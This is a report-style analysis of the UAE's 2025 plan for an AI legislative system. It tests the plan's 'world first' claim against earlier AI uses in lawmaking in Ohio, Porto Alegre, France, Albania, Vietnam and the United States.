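Al Hammadi's most concrete remarks about protecting people from AI decisions concern applying rules, not writing them. In her November 2026 speech, she gave the hypothetical example of an AI agent processing and issuing a trade licence. According to Al Bayan, she said the faster procedure must also be fair to applicants, who must be able to find out which body is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision. She also said the government aimed for a 50% shift towards agentic AI in its work within two years, so such cases may soon be common.

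In the example, the agent issues the licence itself, and a person may become involved only if the applicant objects. This gives people less control than the arrangement she described at Davos, where AI advised and people decided. It may be enough for a routine licence, since an applicant will notice a refusal and has a reason to contest it. It works less well when the agent grants a licence it should have refused, because the applicant has no reason to object.

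These safeguards are also hard to transfer to lawmaking. A shopkeeper who loses money because of a badly chosen amendment receives no individual decision to appeal, and may never learn that an AI system proposed the change. Consultation before the law passes would be the closest equivalent. Al Hammadi said at Davos that the model would help collect feedback from stakeholders on proposed laws, according to Arab News. The government has not said whether it will tell those stakeholders which parts of a proposal came from the system.

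## Was the UAE plan a world first?

The UAE was probably the first country to announce a single national AI system covering every stage of a law, from spotting a gap to measuring the results. It was not the first place to enact an AI-drafted law, and its own system was still unfinished nineteen months after the announcement. Much of the press coverage did not distinguish between announcing such a system, finishing it and enacting a law drafted by AI.

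### The wording of the claim

Dubai Media Office's English text of the Cabinet readout describes the project as the "first integrated regulatory intelligence ecosystem within the UAE Government", a modest claim about one government. A sentence later, it describes the project as "the first of its kind globally", a phrase vague enough to fit almost any new project. Both phrases refer to the system as a whole, and the government did not claim that nobody had ever used AI to write a law.

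Headlines soon dropped the qualifications. The University of Hong Kong's notice of 17 April 2025, *UAE Launches World's First AI-Driven Lawmaking System*, kept the word "integrated" in its text but not in its headline. Three days later, the Financial Times ran Chloe Cornish's report under the headline that the UAE was set to use AI to write laws "in world first". Cornish was more careful in her opening line, describing AI as helping to write legislation at some point in the future.

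On 25 April, Al Khawaldeh told readers of Aletihad that the UAE would be the first country to "actively use AI to help write and review" laws. This version kept the future tense and the word "help", but it now claimed that the UAE would be the first country to use AI in legislation at all, which is much easier to disprove. *AI will soon help draft laws in this Middle Eastern country* (The Star, May 2025) described the decision to bring AI into the legislative process as the world first.

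Some local coverage did not call the plan a world first. *UAE to integrate AI into its legal system*, Al Amir's Gulf News report on the Cabinet meeting, included the official lines on speed, precision and international practice but not that claim.

### How the government presented the plan at home

Sheikh Mohammed promised faster and more precise lawmaking that would make the country's legislation "stand out". Al Khawaldeh listed the plan alongside other firsts, including the UAE's appointment of the world's first AI minister and Abu Dhabi's aim of running the first fully "AI-native" government. Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, an Emirati political commentator quoted in Scottish Legal News' *United Arab Emirates to use AI to write laws*, explained the plan in economic terms, saying the country wants to be a global hub for AI as it already is for finance and logistics. That ambition gives the government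 a reason to advertise being first, whether or not the system improves its laws.

According to the readout, the system also "preserves the national legislative character shaped by the vision of the founding fathers", the rulers who formed the federation in 1971. This seems intended to address a reasonable worry that software that constantly compares UAE law with foreign law could pull the country towards foreign models. Sheikh Mohammed wanted both the best global practices and loyalty to the UAE's own path, but he did not explain who would choose when the two conflict.

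The government also contrasted "traditional static laws" with "living, responsive regulations". It repeated the contrast in January 2026, when, according to UAE Legislation, it promised a move from a "static rulebook" to a "living" ecosystem in the white paper's subtitle. This overstates the change, because by the government's own count, officials had already updated most federal laws without the system.

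### What the Financial Times reported

Outside researchers told Cornish of the Financial Times that the plan went further than anything seen elsewhere, but that details were scant, and they warned about reliability. Their comparison was bound to favour the plan, because it set an announcement against tools that other governments were already using.

Vincent Straub of Oxford considered the plan new because the UAE wanted a system that could "really predict and anticipate" the legal changes it would need. Other governments, he said, treated AI as an assistant that could categorise and draft. He also thought the UAE's approach might save money, because governments often pay law firms to review legislation.

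Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, knew of dozens of smaller uses of AI in legislation but no similar plan. He put the UAE "right there near the top" for ambition, which is a weaker claim than the one in the headline.

McBride also argued that the autocratic UAE has found sweeping digitalisation easier than many democracies have, because it can move fast and experiment. This is plausible for the decision itself, since the Cabinet approved the system and the office in one meeting, with no public debate. Hesham Elrafei, a solicitor and UAE law drafter quoted by Scottish Legal News, presented this as a virtue, saying that in parliaments laws "get stuck in endless political debates". But building the system still requires collecting the laws of seven emirates and connecting them to court rulings, and a ruler's approval does not improve the quality of that data.

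Cornish wrote in her report that other governments were not using AI "to actively suggest changes to current laws by crunching government and legal data", but at least two already were or had announced that they would.

### How the claim grew in retelling

By 25 April, some outlets were describing the plan as already carried out. The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025) states that the UAE "has become" the first nation to implement AI for drafting, reviewing and amending legislation. The Cabinet had approved the project eleven days earlier, and nobody had reported a law completed under it.

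The Pakistani newspaper also wrote in a subheading that the system would "automate 70% of lawmaking". According to the readout, the system would make the process up to 70% faster, and the article itself gives that figure correctly further down. The two claims differ because people could still do every step of a process that had become 70% faster. The article adds a 50% cut in costs and a 35% rise in GDP by 2030, neither of which is in the readout. A tool for preparing laws seems unlikely to raise GDP by that much, so these may be goals of the national AI strategy, which the article also mentions.

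Scottish Legal News wrongly reported that AI would write judicial rulings, executive procedures and public services as well as laws. The error came from Sheikh Mohammed's statement that the office would use AI to connect laws with those three things. The Express Tribune made much the same error. A reader of either article could conclude that the UAE was about to let AI decide court cases.

The Jerusalem Post wrongly credited the Financial Times with saying that the UAE was the first country to "fully introduce" an AI legislative system. Cornish's Financial Times article had described only a plan for such a system.

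### Schneier's objection

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, rejected the world-first claim in *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on his website, Schneier on Security. He argued that the UAE was joining a wider trend, citing a city ordinance in Brazil, an AI model in France and a review of regulations in Ohio. He conceded that the Emirati proposal promised to be more systematic than the AI-written bills that politicians introduce for attention.

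Schneier is less concerned with whether the plan is new than with the power it gives. AI could draft special rules for thousands of separate cases, letting whoever directs it write their preferences into each one. The essay uses political scientist Amy McKay's term "microlegislation" for loopholes so small that readers may miss them until they take effect. Schneier argues that in the UAE, the technology would give hereditary rulers new tools to enact and enforce the policies they already prefer. He considers the proposed platforms for public input the most promising part of the plan, since AI can also help a government listen to the public.

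This is a better reason for concern than the prospect of bizarre machine-made laws, because it does not depend on the AI making mistakes and would be worse if the system worked perfectly. However, the essay imprecisely describes the UAE as spending more than $3 billion to become an AI-native government by 2027. Al Khawaldeh attributes such a plan, worth Dh13 billion (about $3.5 billion), to the emirate of Abu Dhabi.

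### Checking the three precedents

The Brazilian precedent is well supported. In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city's water department charging property owners to replace stolen meters. His instruction was 289 characters long, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). The council passed the bill unanimously that October, and Rosário revealed how he had produced it only after the mayor had approved it. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fox News, that the bill would never have reached a vote if he had said so earlier.

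A document from the Porto Alegre City Council shows that Rosário's office filed ChatGPT's text unchanged, with a justification that broke off mid-sentence because the model had hit its length limit. The council's drafting staff then recast the eight articles as an amendment to a 1987 law and cut one that let the water department issue further rules. Press reports that ChatGPT wrote the whole ordinance therefore overstate its role.

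ChatGPT supplied policy as well as wording. Rosário had asked only for a ban on the charge, but the model added a 30-day deadline for replacing the meter, a waiver of water bills if the department missed it, and an exception for negligent owners. The drafting staff kept all three. The legislature adopted them eighteen months before the meeting at Qasr Al Watan, without knowing that an AI had suggested them.

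France is a weaker precedent because its model condenses what legislators have already proposed. *LLaMandement* (2024) describes how the French government adapted LLaMA, an existing language model, to summarise amendments and help prepare briefing notes. This could save a lot of time, since ministries handle tens of thousands of amendments a year, averaging about two pages each. Cornish had mentioned summarising bills as something other governments did, so the French case does not contradict her.

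Ohio was using AI to review its existing rules before the UAE announced its plan. Chow (2020) reported that the state would use AI to sort through every page of its laws and administrative code, after which staff would decide which rules were redundant or outdated. By the end of 2023 the state had removed 2.2 million words, according to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024). That is about an eighth of the 17.4 million words that Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, said the code contained. The AI had found thousands of pages on lottery games that nobody had played for decades.

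The word count comes from Husted's office, and deleting rules for discontinued lottery games is easier than deciding what a new law should contain. Still, the software examined a body of rules and suggested changes five years before the UAE's announcement, in a state with an elected legislature. In March 2025 Husted, by then a US senator, proposed a bill to do the same every year for the more than 180,000 pages of federal regulations. Agency experts would decide what to remove, according to the Office of Senator Jon Husted's *Husted introduces bill leveraging AI to increase efficiency within federal code* (2025).

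### Albania and Vietnam

Schneier's essay omits the closest national precedent. In December 2023 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced a plan to use ChatGPT to help the country join the European Union. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT could help a country get into the EU* (2023), the AI would translate EU measures, identify the changes needed in Albanian law and analyse their impact.

In early 2025 the Albanian Government presented an AI module for adapting its laws to EU rules, inside a platform that more than 1,400 specialists used every day. Prime Minister Edi Rama said that the model showed officials where Albanian and EU law differed, and that the justice ministry was using AI to find overlaps among Albania's own laws, according to CE Report's *AI to fast-track Albania's EU Integration, says Rama*. He also called Albania the only country using AI to adapt its laws to EU rules,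 according to Euronews Albania's *Rama*.

Albania later became better known for Diella, an AI-generated "minister" responsible for public procurement (Jones, 2025, *Can Edi Rama’s AI minister propel Albania on path to EU membership?*). The legal work is more relevant here, but it is narrower than the Emirati plan because EU law sets the rules Albania must match, while the UAE's system would have to work out which foreign rules are worth following.

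Vietnam began a similar effort a month before the UAE. On 18 March 2025 the justice ministry announced that its minister had ordered a plan for AI to support the drafting and review of legal documents, including checks for conflicts, overlaps and constitutionality. Trí Minh reports in *The Ministry of Justice applies AI to appraise documents* that officials had already tested a virtual assistant, with mixed results.

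By 2026 Vietnam's plans were very similar to the UAE's. The ministry wanted to link laws, court rulings, administrative procedures and public feedback in machine-readable form, VietnamPlus reported. It acknowledged that most AI work was still in pilots, and that the pilot systems made so many errors that people had to check much of the output. The UAE has published no comparable assessment. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Ministry proposes AI use in lawmaking while retaining human accountability* describes a draft law that would allow AI at every stage but leave responsibility with the authorities. The ministry planned to submit it to the National Assembly in October 2026. If enacted, it would put into statute a principle that the UAE has so far set out only in policy statements.

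### American "firsts" after April 2025

In July 2025 Virginia ordered that agentic AI review all its regulations and guidance to flag redundancies and conflicts with statute. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) describes this as the first such use by a state government. Ohio had reviewed its code with AI years earlier, so the claim depends on the word "agentic", much as the UAE's claim depends on "integrated".

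The US Department of Transportation went further in using AI to draft rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to write federal regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an as yet unpublished aviation rule. Gregory Zerzan, its general counsel, called it the first agency "fully enabled to use AI to draft rules", though a senior technology official in the administration dismissed the talk of leadership as "very much a marketing thing". Zerzan told colleagues that "good enough" would do, and he wanted a complete draft within 30 days of the original idea.

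At a demonstration for staff, Gemini produced something resembling a notice of a proposed rule. One attendee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

### Drafting, announcing and operating

The UAE was not the first to draft a law with AI. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre did so in 2023, and earlier undisclosed cases may exist. The UAE could not yet claim to be the first country to do so either, because no UAE law is known to have come from its new system.

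The case for being first to announce a national system covering the whole legislative cycle is much stronger.

| Project | Review of existing rules | Drafting | Measuring effects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2020 | Redundant and outdated rules | Not reported | Not reported | Used to cut the code |
| Porto Alegre, 2023 | None | One ordinance | None | Enacted |
| Albania, 2023 | Comparison with EU law | Adapting EU rules | Planned for EU-related changes | Module presented in early 2025 |
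| Vietnam, March 2025 | Conflicts and legality | Planned support | Not reported | Mostly pilots in 2026 |
| UAE, April 2025 | Planned | Planned | Planned for all laws | In development in November 2026 |

Albania comes closest, but its project served only one goal, EU membership. Straub's point also still holds, because Ohio looked for rules that were no longer useful and Albania worked towards a known standard, while the UAE wanted to predict needs that nobody had yet identified. Some doubt remains about whether the UAE was first, since a ministry can make such plans without foreign press coverage. Vietnam's instruction of March 2025 received much less attention than the UAE plan, perhaps partly because nobody called it a world first.

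No country appears to have operated such a system. The UAE was still building its version when Al Bayan reported on it in November 2026, and Vietnam was working on something similar. The UAE could still be first, but if the release planned for 2027 is mainly a database with a search for overlaps, it will be closer to what Ohio and Albania already had than to the system the Cabinet announced.
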